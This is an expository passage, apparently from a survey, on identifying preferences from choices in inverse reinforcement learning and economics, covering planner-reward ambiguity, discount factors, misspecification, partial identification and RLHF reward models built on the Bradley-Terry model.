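Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They argue in four steps that this doesn't select the true pair:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits therefore needs only a little extra code to output the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
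2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into one for the indifferent pair or the short-sighted pair. These are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair into its opposite, so an anti-rational agent with reward −*R* is about as simple as a rational agent with reward *R*.
4. The true pair is more complex than the pairs in step 2, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail.

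The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Some condition like this is needed because one can always invent a language in which any chosen pair has the shortest code.

The fourth step is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and an accurate planner would have to include the size of every such effect. They add that people disagree about which choices are rational, so anyone describing a person's biases has to assume answers that the policy doesn't determine.

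This seems plausible, but much of the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the true pair were as simple as any other, simplicity still couldn't distinguish a reward from its opposite, because of the third step. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

### What else the analyst can use

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

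Even the weak assumption that the agent does better than chance by its own standards rules out the anti-rational and indifferent pairs in the table. The short-sighted pair remains possible because the agent's behaviour is optimal for that pair's reward.

A more detailed approach models particular biases. In 2015, Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about delays that start now. The inferred preferences can be wrong if the person has a bias that the model leaves out.

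The analyst can also calibrate the choice model on a task whose goal is known. Suppose the traveller chooses between two complicated discounts, one of which is worth 5 euros more, and she picks the better one 73 percent of the time. If she wants to save money, her noise scale is 5 euros, and the analyst can use this figure to study her choice of train. But she may be more careful with trains than with discounts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the choice model and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

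Other evidence about the person may also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob is playing as though he has it. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the winning cards. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites.

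If we could see how Alice reached her decision, we could check whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would need to know what each part of her reasoning refers to, which is hard to establish for a human brain. It is more practical to watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. When she knows that hers is better, she will call if she wants money and fold if she wants Bob to win. For this test, we have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

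### How patient is the agent?

The short-sighted pair is hard to rule out partly because the analyst doesn't know how much the agent cares about the future. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026), most studies fix the discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, but studies that estimate it often find lower values.

Rust in 1994 and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 showed that the discount factor β can't be determined from choices if the rewards are unrestricted. Even restricting the rewards may not be enough. Suppose the analyst knows that the reward depends only on the room and is higher in B by an unknown amount *d*. The log odds of moving from A are then β*d*, and so are the log odds of staying in B. The observed log odds of 0.9 fit a discount factor of 0.9 with *d* = 1, but also 0.5 with *d* = 1.8 and 0.1 with *d*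 = 9.

This time, locking the door from A's side helps. Leaving B is now permanent, which matters more to a patient agent. The agent stays in B 95.9 percent of the time with a discount factor of 0.9 and *d* = 1, but only 79.2 percent with a discount factor of 0.5 and *d* = 1.8. Among all the combinations that fit the open-door behaviour, the percentage for staying rises steadily with the discount factor, from 71.1 towards 100, so observing it would identify both the discount factor and *d*.

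In 2020, Abbring and Daljord showed that an analyst can sometimes use an exclusion restriction instead of a new environment. An exclusion restriction is the assumption that two combinations of state and action give the same payoff today. If they lead to different futures, a difference in behaviour can reveal how much the agent values the future.

For instance, suppose the express costs 20 euros more than the slow train, and on some mornings the express ticket comes with a voucher worth 10 euros next month, which doesn't affect today's journey. The traveller chooses the express 27 percent of the time without the voucher and 69 percent of the time with it, so her log odds of choosing it rise by 1.8, from −1 to 0.8. At a noise scale of 5 euros, the voucher is worth 9 euros to her now, so her monthly discount factor is 0.9.

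In this example, the analyst knows what the future benefit is worth. Usually the analyst has to calculate it from later choices. The discount factor enters that calculation repeatedly, so more than one discount factor may solve the resulting equation. Abbring and Daljord proved that the solutions can be listed one by one, and a later paper showed that there are at most as many solutions as states.

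Hao and colleagues use assumptions that economists often make about the shape of payoffs, such as that a payoff rises with the price of a crop, or that it rises more and more slowly. Equalities between payoffs give polynomial equations in the discount factor, and inequalities give bounds on it. The analyst doesn't need to fix the payoff of an anchor action.

With *J* states, their method requires at least *J* + 1 restrictions, so the two rooms need three. We have three if both actions have the same reward in each room and the reward in A is 0, but we have already seen that these don't identify the discount factor. The theorem excludes cases where the polynomials are zero for every discount factor. They are here, because the choices in B only give the same information as the choices in A.

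Hao and colleagues applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. They allowed for several types of field and studied one type in which farmers planted corn after corn about 40 percent of the time. Assuming that payoffs rise with market profitability, they found a discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. The interval is wide but lies entirely below the usual range of 0.9 to 0.99, so a conventional value would have been wrong for these farmers.

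That conclusion depends on the method's assumption that the farmers' beliefs match the actual transition probabilities. A farmer who underestimated how much crop rotation helps next year's harvest would look impatient.

### Liking the long road, or being misinformed

A driver takes a coast road that takes 40 minutes when the motorway would take 30. She may enjoy the view enough to give up ten minutes, or she may think the motorway takes 45. Watching her make the same trip again won't reveal which explanation is right, but telling her the true travel time might, since a misinformed driver would then have a reason to switch.

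Economists usually avoid this ambiguity by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. In the earlier problem with 10 states and 3 actions, the policy already provided too few numbers to determine the rewards. Without rational expectations, beliefs about the transitions would add 270 unknowns, and an unknown discount factor would add one more.

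If the reward is known, however, the analyst can use choices to recover beliefs. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) do this for professional tennis players in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*. They assume that a server wants only to win the current service game, so winning is worth 1 and losing 0. The server aims each serve at the receiver's left, right or body. For each direction, the server has beliefs about how likely the serve is to land in and, if it does, how likely the server is to win the point.

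Anderson and colleagues estimate these chances in two ways. The first uses only what happened after each serve. The second is the set of chances that best fits those outcomes, among the sets that would make the server's choices of direction sensible. They interpret this second set as the server's beliefs. The two estimates should agree if servers have correct beliefs and act on them.

The first set implies that servers could do much better. Nadal won 71 percent of his service games against Djokovic, and the best strategy would have won about 92 percent if Djokovic hadn't adapted to it. Anderson and colleagues attribute such shortfalls mainly to wrong beliefs rather than an inability to optimize.

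The beliefs recovered from a tennis player's serves depend on how far ahead the player is assumed to plan. If Murray thought about the whole game when serving to Djokovic, his choices imply that he expected to win only 58 percent of his service games, when he won 72 percent. If he thought only about the current point, they imply an expectation of 72 percent. Among ten pairings of top players, a model in which servers plan only for the current point fitted best in four, a model in which they consider only the current serve in three, and the whole-game model in one. In the other two, a flexible description of behaviour fitted better than any model in which servers optimize.

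Researchers also disagree about how much error there is to explain. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, studied nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to what game theory predicts. Anderson and colleagues' tests are more sensitive because they follow the whole game and include serves at the body, but the tests use only about 1,000 to 2,400 serves for each of the ten pairings. Even in tennis, researchers are assuming that they know the reward. A server who was saving energy for later games might appear to have mistaken beliefs about the current one.

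### Risk aversion and noise

Attitudes to risk can be ambiguous even when the noise scale is known. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, give the example of a choice between a sure 5 dollars and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with probability 0.1 and 1 dollar otherwise. A common formula for the utility of *x* dollars is

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\omega}}{1-\omega},$$

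where a higher ω means more aversion to risk. (When ω is 1, the formula becomes ln *x*.) The usual approach is to calculate the expected utility of each option and put the results into the logit formula. With a noise scale of 1, two very different people then behave alike:

| Risk aversion ω | Utility of gamble | Utility of sure 5 dollars | Chance of taking the gamble | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble |
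|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.44 | 4.38 | 28% | 3.35 dollars |
| 1.5 | −1.83 | −0.89 | 28% | 1.20 dollars |

Raising ω makes the gamble less attractive relative to the sure payment, but it also shrinks the differences in utility, while the noise stays the same size. The second effect is stronger above an ω of about 0.75, so the chance of taking the gamble falls to 22 percent at that point and then rises towards 50 percent. An extremely cautious person with an ω of 5 takes it 44 percent of the time. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that with the standard utility formulas and independent noise, this reversal eventually occurs for every pair of options in which one is riskier than the other.

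A different choice can distinguish the two people. If the sure payment is 2 dollars, the first takes the gamble 71 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. But if the noise scale is also unknown, far more than two possibilities fit the original choice. For example, an ω of 3 with a noise scale of 0.46 also gives 28 percent.

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend adding the noise to ω itself, as though a person were a little more cautious on some days than on others. The chance of taking the riskier option then always falls as average risk aversion rises. In experimental data from 253 people, they estimated risk aversion at 0.66 with noise in the utilities and 0.75 with noise in ω. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The estimated curvature therefore depends on where the model puts the noise.

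The practical difference may be smaller than it looks from these numbers. By our calculation, the gamble above is worth 2.17 dollars to someone with an ω of 0.66 and 1.93 dollars to someone with an ω of 0.75. Apesteguia and Ballester found a similar reversal for patience, but it usually appears only with long delays. Their two estimates of impatience were almost identical.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024) think in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* that some of this criticism goes too far, because it isn't always clear that more cautious people should be less likely to take the riskier option. They show that some models with noise in the evaluations meet a weaker standard, including one that applies the noise to the sure amount worth as much as each gamble. In our example, noise of 1 dollar in these amounts would separate the two people clearly, with the first taking the gamble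 16 percent of the time and the second 2 percent.

### When the choice model is wrong

Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic choice model will describe people exactly, so analysts need to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. They derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard IRL models before the inferred reward is wrong.

In the two-room example, the harm from a wrong discount factor depends heavily on the analyst's other assumptions. Suppose the analyst correctly uses staying as the anchor action, with a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B, but assumes the wrong discount factor β. The earlier method then gives a reward of (0.9 − β)/(1 − β) for moving to B and 0.1/(1 − β) for moving to A.

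| Assumed discount factor | Move to B | Move to A | Tries the locked door from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (correct) | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.91 | −0.11 | 1.11 | 47% |
| 0.95 | −1 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.99 | −9 | 10 | 0.01% |

All four discount factors are within the range that most studies use, and all four sets of rewards fit the open-door choices perfectly. If the analyst instead assumed, also correctly, that the reward depends only on the room, a discount factor of 0.99 would cause only a small error, with the difference between the rooms estimated at 0.91 instead of 1.

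A large mistake about the agent's beliefs can be equally harmless. If the agent wrongly believes that moving works only half the time, it moves from A 69 percent of the time instead of 71. An analyst who assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct and that only the room matters would again estimate the difference at 0.91.

Measuring the error in a reward also takes care, because the numerical distance between rewards can be misleading. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for being in B are numerically close, but they rank the rooms in opposite orders. The original and shaped rewards lead to the same behaviour with the door open, even though they are far apart. Skalse and Abate criticize earlier work by Hong and colleagues for relying on this distance, and use specially designed measures instead.

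They also describe 2021 experiments in which Chan and colleagues (not the group that wrote the inverse optimization survey) tested many models of human bias. Wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that being wrong about which options a person had could sometimes be catastrophic.

For example, the traveller values an hour at 30 euros and would pay for the express on 73 percent of mornings if it cost 10 euros and 27 percent if it cost 20. Suppose the express sells out before she arrives on half of all mornings, and the analyst doesn't know. The analyst sees her take it on 37 percent of mornings at 10 euros and 13 percent at 20, and concludes that she values an hour at less than 12 euros. The logit model fits both percentages exactly, so the analyst can't detect the mistake from her choices,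 but could from the railway's ticket records.

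## Deciding what can be concluded from the settings that remain

Several settings will often still fit after these remedies. The results can be useful anyway, because many questions have the same answer under every one of them. A conclusion is safe if it holds for every setting in the identified set.

To prove this, let *g*(θ) be the answer to some question when the setting is θ. The true setting always belongs to the identified set, because it predicts the data it generates. So if *g* has the same value throughout the set, that value is the true answer. If two settings in the set give different answers, unlimited data would look the same whichever of them was true. Any method that uses only those data would return the same answer in both cases, and would be wrong in at least one.

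The proof assumes that the choice model is right. An analyst who isn't sure that the agent does better than chance by its own standards has to add the anti-rational settings to the set. The analyst may still be able to predict the agent's behaviour, but can no longer draw conclusions about what is good for the agent.

### Three questions about the two rooms

For the agent in the two rooms, the identified set contains the original rewards and all their shaped versions, with a free number *h* for each room.

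If nothing changes next year, it will move from A 71.1 percent of the time according to every reward in the set, so this prediction is safe.

If someone locked the door from A's side, the log odds that it would try to leave A would be 0.9(h(B) − h(A)). This value can be any number, so the data fit any probability between 0 and 1.

The value of starting in B is 13.41 − h(B), which can also be any number. Even the ranking of the rooms is undetermined, because B is better than A by 1 − (h(B) − h(A)), which can be positive or negative.

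### Which changes have predictable effects

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out which predictions about changed conditions, or counterfactuals, are safe in this sense. They call a counterfactual identified if all the payoffs that fit the observed choices lead to the same response. In terms of shaping, rewards that were equivalent before the change must still be equivalent after it.

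Adding a fixed amount to some rewards passes this test. A fixed tuition subsidy, for example, raises the same payoffs by the same amount under every reward in the set, so the differences between those rewards do not change. The gain in welfare is also the same under every reward in the set, because *h* appears in the value both before and after the subsidy and cancels.

Removing an option passes the test if the remaining options still lead where they did before. Suppose the agent can no longer choose to leave B. It would then move from A 61.3 percent of the time under both the original reward and the shaped reward with h(B) = 10. Locking the door from A's side fails the test because the agent can still choose to move, but the move now leads somewhere else.

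When every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, the remaining settings all give the same prediction for behaviour but not for welfare. Their predictions generally differ when only some rewards change by a percentage. For instance, an analyst cannot predict the effect of raising the cost of replacing a bus engine by 10 percent without knowing more about that cost. Predictions also usually differ when one group is given the payoffs of another. When a new option is added, the predictions are the same only if its payoffs and transitions are suitable mixtures of those of the existing options.

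Kalouptsidi and her co-authors show how much this matters by simulating a firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. The firm pays an entry cost, pays a fixed cost while it stays, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Analysts usually set the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. The table shows the results for a firm outside the market when demand is low.

| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
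|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entering, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance with entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Gain in the firm's value from the 10% cut | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

With the true entry cost of 9, a 10 percent subsidy is the same as a subsidy of 0.9. But an analyst who sets the scrap value to zero infers a negative entry cost, and cutting a negative cost by 10 percent brings it closer to zero, which acts as a tax on entry. A government that wants a reliable forecast from such a model should ask about a subsidy of a fixed amount rather than a percentage.

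Knowing part of the payoffs can make other predictions safe. When the simulation changed how demand moves from one period to the next, all three versions again predicted the same chance of entering, 87.0 percent. A change in transitions would normally fail the test, but this one passes because the analyst already knows the firm's operating profit at each level of demand from data on prices and quantities.

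The same contrast appears in real data on American farmland, where owners choose each year whether to plant crops. One version of the model assumed that switching to other land uses had zero cost. The other used resale prices of land to measure its long-run value, and the data rejected the zero-cost assumption. Both versions gave the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. Their predictions differed for a change resembling a fertilizer tax, which raises the cost of replanting by a tenth of the benefit of resting the land for a year. The zero-cost version predicted 32 percent more cropland, while the version with land prices predicted 16 percent less.

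This is because the zeros implied that planting costs about $720 an acre straight after a crop and $2,580 after a year's rest, which made rest look harmful, so the tax acted as a subsidy in the model. The land-price version put these costs at about $1,230 and $1,120, which is more plausible, though it relies on resale prices matching what the land is worth to its owners.

### Estimating differences in value

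We can never safely draw conclusions about the level of welfare, so it's better to ask how much one policy gains over another. Shaping doesn't affect comparisons between plans that start in the same state. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) prove this in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* for any two policies, as long as both face the original transitions and discount factor.

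The analyst can therefore calculate the difference in value using any reward in the set, including the log-probability reward. In the two-room example, suppose we want the agent's gain, starting from A, from following its usual policy rather than staying in A permanently, leaving out private shocks. Under the original reward, the usual policy yields 6.40 and staying yields 0. Under the log-probability reward, they yield −6.01 and −12.41, so the gain is 6.40 in both cases.

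This makes a reward that looked useless earlier usable, but only for these comparisons. If someone locks the door, always trying it gains 0 over never trying it under the original reward, but 9 under the log-probability reward.

With finite data, the analyst also needs a margin of error. Van der Laan and his co-authors fit the choice probabilities with any flexible machine-learning method and calculate the value from the logarithms of those probabilities. Errors in the fit would bias the result, so they add a weighted average of the gaps between the agent's actual actions and those expected under the fitted probabilities, plus a similar term for the transitions. This correction removes the main effect of the fitting errors and gives valid confidence intervals in large samples.

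The method covers the gain or loss from removing an option, such as a treatment that doctors may no longer use. It requires a known discount factor and a reasonable number of observations of every action. The gain or loss is measured in units of noise.

### Matching the data to the question

The rule can also guide the choice of data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function *f* that turns a reward into observations, and a use as a function *g* that turns it into an answer. The source is good enough for the use if

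$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad\text{implies}\quad g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. Applying the same test to two sources gives an ordering, in which one source is at least as informative as another if its data would be enough to work out the other's.

Another ambiguity arises when the reward can depend on where an action leads. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, so we can't tell them apart from the agent's behaviour. If the chance of A rises to 90 percent, the first average stays at 1 and the second rises to 1.8, so the two rewards may predict different behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who learns a reward in one place and uses it in another, such as learning it in a simulator and using it in a factory, or learning it from tests of an AI agent and applying it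 to the agent's later work.

Comparisons of paths avoid this problem. A person watches two recordings of an agent and says which is better. They pick the one with the higher total reward more often when the gap is larger. If one recording shows the agent staying in A for one period and the other shows it staying in B for one period, the person picks B 73 percent of the time under the original reward and 50 percent under the shaped reward with h(B) = 10.

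As with a perfect agent's behaviour, comparisons made without error can reveal less than comparisons with some errors. Suppose every path lasts one step, and the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 3. A person who always picks the better path would give the same answers if the rewards were 0, 1 and 1.5. But a coin toss between the worst and best outcomes is better than a sure 1 under the first set of rewards, where it averages 1.5, and worse under the second, where it averages 0.75.

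The table assumes unlimited data and ignores rewards for moves that never happen. "New odds" means the same moves are possible but their probabilities have changed. We worked out the answers in the last two columns ourselves from the paper's results.

| Data | What can still vary | Best policy here? | Better starting state? | Best policy under new odds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect agent's policy | Anything that keeps the same actions best | Yes | No | No |
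| Noisy agent's policy | Shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its outcomes | Yes | No | No |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Shaping with the same *h* in every starting state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of paths | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of paths | In some environments, everything but the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not always | Not always | Not always |

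The ambiguity is usually harmless if the aim is only to find the best policy in the environment the data came from. Combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone, provided that neither source's data can be worked out from the other's. But Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar ambiguity within one environment, so data from a second environment may help more.

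Comparisons look very good in this table partly because of the assumed noise. If errors follow the logit formula, the exact probability of each answer shows how far apart two paths are in value, but estimating that probability requires many answers about the same pair. Skalse and his co-authors warn that many other kinds of noise would not reveal this difference.

### When the answer varies

When a question has no single answer, the analyst can still report the lowest and highest possible answers. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) do this for outcomes such as average welfare in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, adding mild restrictions that gradually narrow the range. An earlier version of their work, *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, shows that when the outcome is a single number, the possible answers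 form an interval whose ends can be found by optimization.

For the locked door, the range without any restrictions is 0 to 100 percent. If we assume that the immediate rewards for staying and moving differ by at most 1 in each room, the range narrows to 27 to 73 percent. If we also assume that moving from A is no more pleasant than staying there, it narrows to 27 to 50 percent. If we assume the same for B, the answer is exactly 50 percent, because the open-door behaviour implies that any extra pleasure in moving from A is matched by an equal displeasure in moving from B. Seeing all four results lets readers decide which assumptions to accept.

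Bounds can also show how much a prediction depends on the choice model. The traveller pays for the express on 73 percent of mornings at 10 euros and 27 percent at 20. At 25 euros, the logit model predicts 12 percent. If we assume only that a higher price never makes her more likely to pay, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 27 percent. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, compute such ranges for much larger models by letting the distribution of private shocks differ from the assumed one by a chosen amount. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) bounds the share of a population that is better off at one set of prices than at another.

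Bounds may be too wide to show which option is better. Someone who has to act anyway can choose the option whose worst case is best. Suppose we must put the agent in one of the two rooms, and we again assume that the rewards for staying and moving differ by at most 1. Then B could be better than A by as much as 2.11 or worse by as much as 0.11. The most we could lose by choosing B is 0.11, compared with 2.11 for A, so B is the cautious choice.

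That answer depends on the assumed limit, because the worst cases lie at the edge of the set. Without a limit, either room could be worse by any amount. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which every policy has an unlimited worst-case loss unless the analyst bounds the rewards. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), which is about choosing treatments, adds that judging policies by their worst case can be too cautious and may still not produce a recommendation, especially when there are many treatments.

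If there is time to learn more, the analyst can look for two settings that lead to different conclusions, and then for an observation for which they give different predictions. For example, the two settings might be the original reward and the shaped one with h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 1.11, the largest value our limit allows. If we ask the agent to compare one period of staying in each room, it prefers B 73 percent of the time under the original reward and 71 percent under the shaped one. If we ask which room it would rather start in, the figures are 73 and 47 percent, so this question needs far fewer answers to tell the two rewards apart.

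Asking people takes time and money, and their answers to hypothetical questions may not match what they would do. Records of outcomes are an alternative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) suggests using the results of past medical care to fix the average reward in each state. This selects one reward from the set, but it assumes the records measure what the doctors were trying to achieve.

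The remaining option is to withhold a full conclusion but still report a partial one. *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Partial Welfare Ordering* (2019) bounds the difference in welfare between each pair of treatment plans, ranks the pairs where the bounds allow it, and keeps every plan that isn't ranked below another. It is important to bound the difference directly because it can be known even when the two values aren't. In the two-room example, the value of the usual policy and the value of staying in A could each be any number, but the usual policy is always better by 6.40.

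Declining to draw a conclusion also has a drawback, because somebody still has to decide, and the current arrangement often continues even if it is one of the worse options.

### Reporting the result

A report of inferred preferences should let readers see which conclusions come from the choices and which from the analyst's assumptions. It should list restrictions that could be false separately from normalizations in Gao's sense. For the two rooms, it could look like this:

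| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Choice model | Logit choices with noise scale 1, discount factor 0.9 and correct beliefs about where each action leads |
| Equivalent settings | Every shaped version of the fitted reward, with one free number per room |
| Restrictions imposed | Rewards for staying and moving differ by at most 1 in each room |
| Conclusions that survive without the restriction | The agent moves from A 71% of the time, or 61% if it may no longer leave B. Its usual policy earns 6.40 more than staying in A |
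| Conclusions that need the restriction | It would try a locked door in A between 27% and 73% of the time. Starting in B is at most 0.11 worse than starting in A |

These figures assume the analyst knows the exact choice probabilities. With real data, each single answer needs a confidence interval, and each range needs a margin at both ends.

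## Reward models and the goals of AI systems

AI developers infer objectives from choices when they train chatbots. They usually show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that gives every answer a score. They then train the chatbot further to favour high-scoring answers, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers have also begun to look for an objective that would explain a finished language model's outputs.

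### Scores that compare answers to one prompt

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which is the logit formula for two options with the noise scale set to 1. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers *y* to *y′* is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]\bigr)}.$$

If we add to every score an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, every probability stays the same, because a logit model depends only on differences between scores. The identified set therefore has one free number per prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that when the score is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify only those combinations of weights that affect differences between answers. A feature that is the same for both answers, such as the topic of the prompt, could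 have any weight.

This doesn't matter for the usual kind of training, which maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},$$

where β sets the size of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding $c(x)$ multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, so the trained chatbot is the same.

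This ambiguity matters when developers compare scores across prompts. If two answers to a medical question score 0 and 1, and two answers to a coding question score 2 and 3, the lower medical scores don't show that the chatbot is worse at medicine, because scores of 5 and 6 for the medical answers would fit people's choices equally well. For the same reason, a rule that withholds every answer scoring below 1.5 would be arbitrary.

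### Chains of comparisons

Developers also use the Bradley-Terry model to rank chatbots. If people compare chatbot A only with B, and C only with D, we can add 10 to the scores of both C and D without changing the model's predictions for either pair. Each separate group of items adds another number that we can choose freely in this way. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a global ranking requires a chain of comparisons between any two items. Comparing B with C would link all four chatbots.

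Comparing two chatbots through a long chain of other chatbots is less precise than comparing them directly. If two chatbots are equally good, 100 direct votes give a standard error of 0.2 for the difference in their scores. A chain of three links with 100 votes each gives 0.35. If only ten votes connect two large groups, the standard error for the difference between a chatbot in one group and a chatbot in the other can't be much below 0.63, however many votes there are within each group.

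In reward modelling, each prompt is a separate group, because people compare answers only to the same prompt. The groups are linked by the assumption that the same features matter in the same way for every prompt. Suppose answers to safety questions differ only in politeness and answers to coding questions differ only in accuracy. The reward model can learn a weight for each feature, but the trade-off between them depends on assuming that people judge both kinds of answer equally carefully. Comparisons between a polite but inaccurate answer and a rude but accurate one would provide direct evidence of that trade-off.

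In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure how well training comparisons cover the answers a reward model will later rank. Their measure, connectivity, is low when two reward models can agree closely on the training comparisons but disagree on the test answers. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general questions like those in UltraFeedback, one of the four.

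| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Gap between scores | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets focus on safety and did worst, although their score gaps were larger than SHP's. Four datasets are too few to show that connectivity was the cause, and the dataset with the lowest connectivity did slightly better than HH-RLHF.

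### When the Bradley-Terry model is false

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences follow one consistent order. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 70 percent to 30. If the data contain all three comparisons equally often, the best fit gives all the answers the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two comparisons perfectly and predicts that A beats C 84 percent of the time, but the true figure is 30 percent. The two comparisons determine a single prediction for A against C only because the model assumes a consistent order, which these preferences don't have.

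Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The fit gives more weight to pairs that people compare more often, so when the model is false, the scores depend partly on which comparisons the developer chose to collect.

One test compared simulated choices that followed the model with simulated choices that didn't, where both had the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the scores were close to their targets in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model was true and 6.6 when it was false. A developer therefore could not conclude that the model was right from seeing the scores settle as the data grew.

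The model holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers in the data are independent. Pukdee and colleagues warn that this independence may fail when someone produces the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

### What disagreement between annotators means

Suppose 70 percent of annotators choose answer A over B. Perhaps everyone leans towards A and answers somewhat randomly. Perhaps 70 percent always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. Or perhaps many have no preference and guess because the form offers no other option.

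Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which combinations fit. Count A as +1 and B as −1, so that the average answer μ is 0.4. Let α be the share of responses that are really guesses, split evenly between A and B, and let τ be the variance between people's own average answers. Anonymous choices determine μ but allow any values with

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

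In this case, α can range from 0 to 0.6. If nobody is guessing, τ can range from 0 (pure noise) to 0.84 (two fixed camps).

Asking people the same question twice determines τ, and letting them abstain determines α. Two different annotators disagree 42 percent of the time. If people also contradict themselves 42 percent of the time, the disagreement is all noise, and if they never do, there are two camps. In general, τ is twice the difference between the rate of disagreement between annotators and the rate of self-contradiction. This assumes that people answer independently the second time, which they may not do if they remember their first answer.

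Pairwise choices can also hide groups of annotators with different preferences. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six rankings were equally common. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise choices can't identify such groups and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. But linking each person's choices also helps. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, whereas only a third would if all six rankings were equally common. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that infer hidden groups and train a separate policy for each, but anonymous pairwise choices alone may not be enough for these methods.

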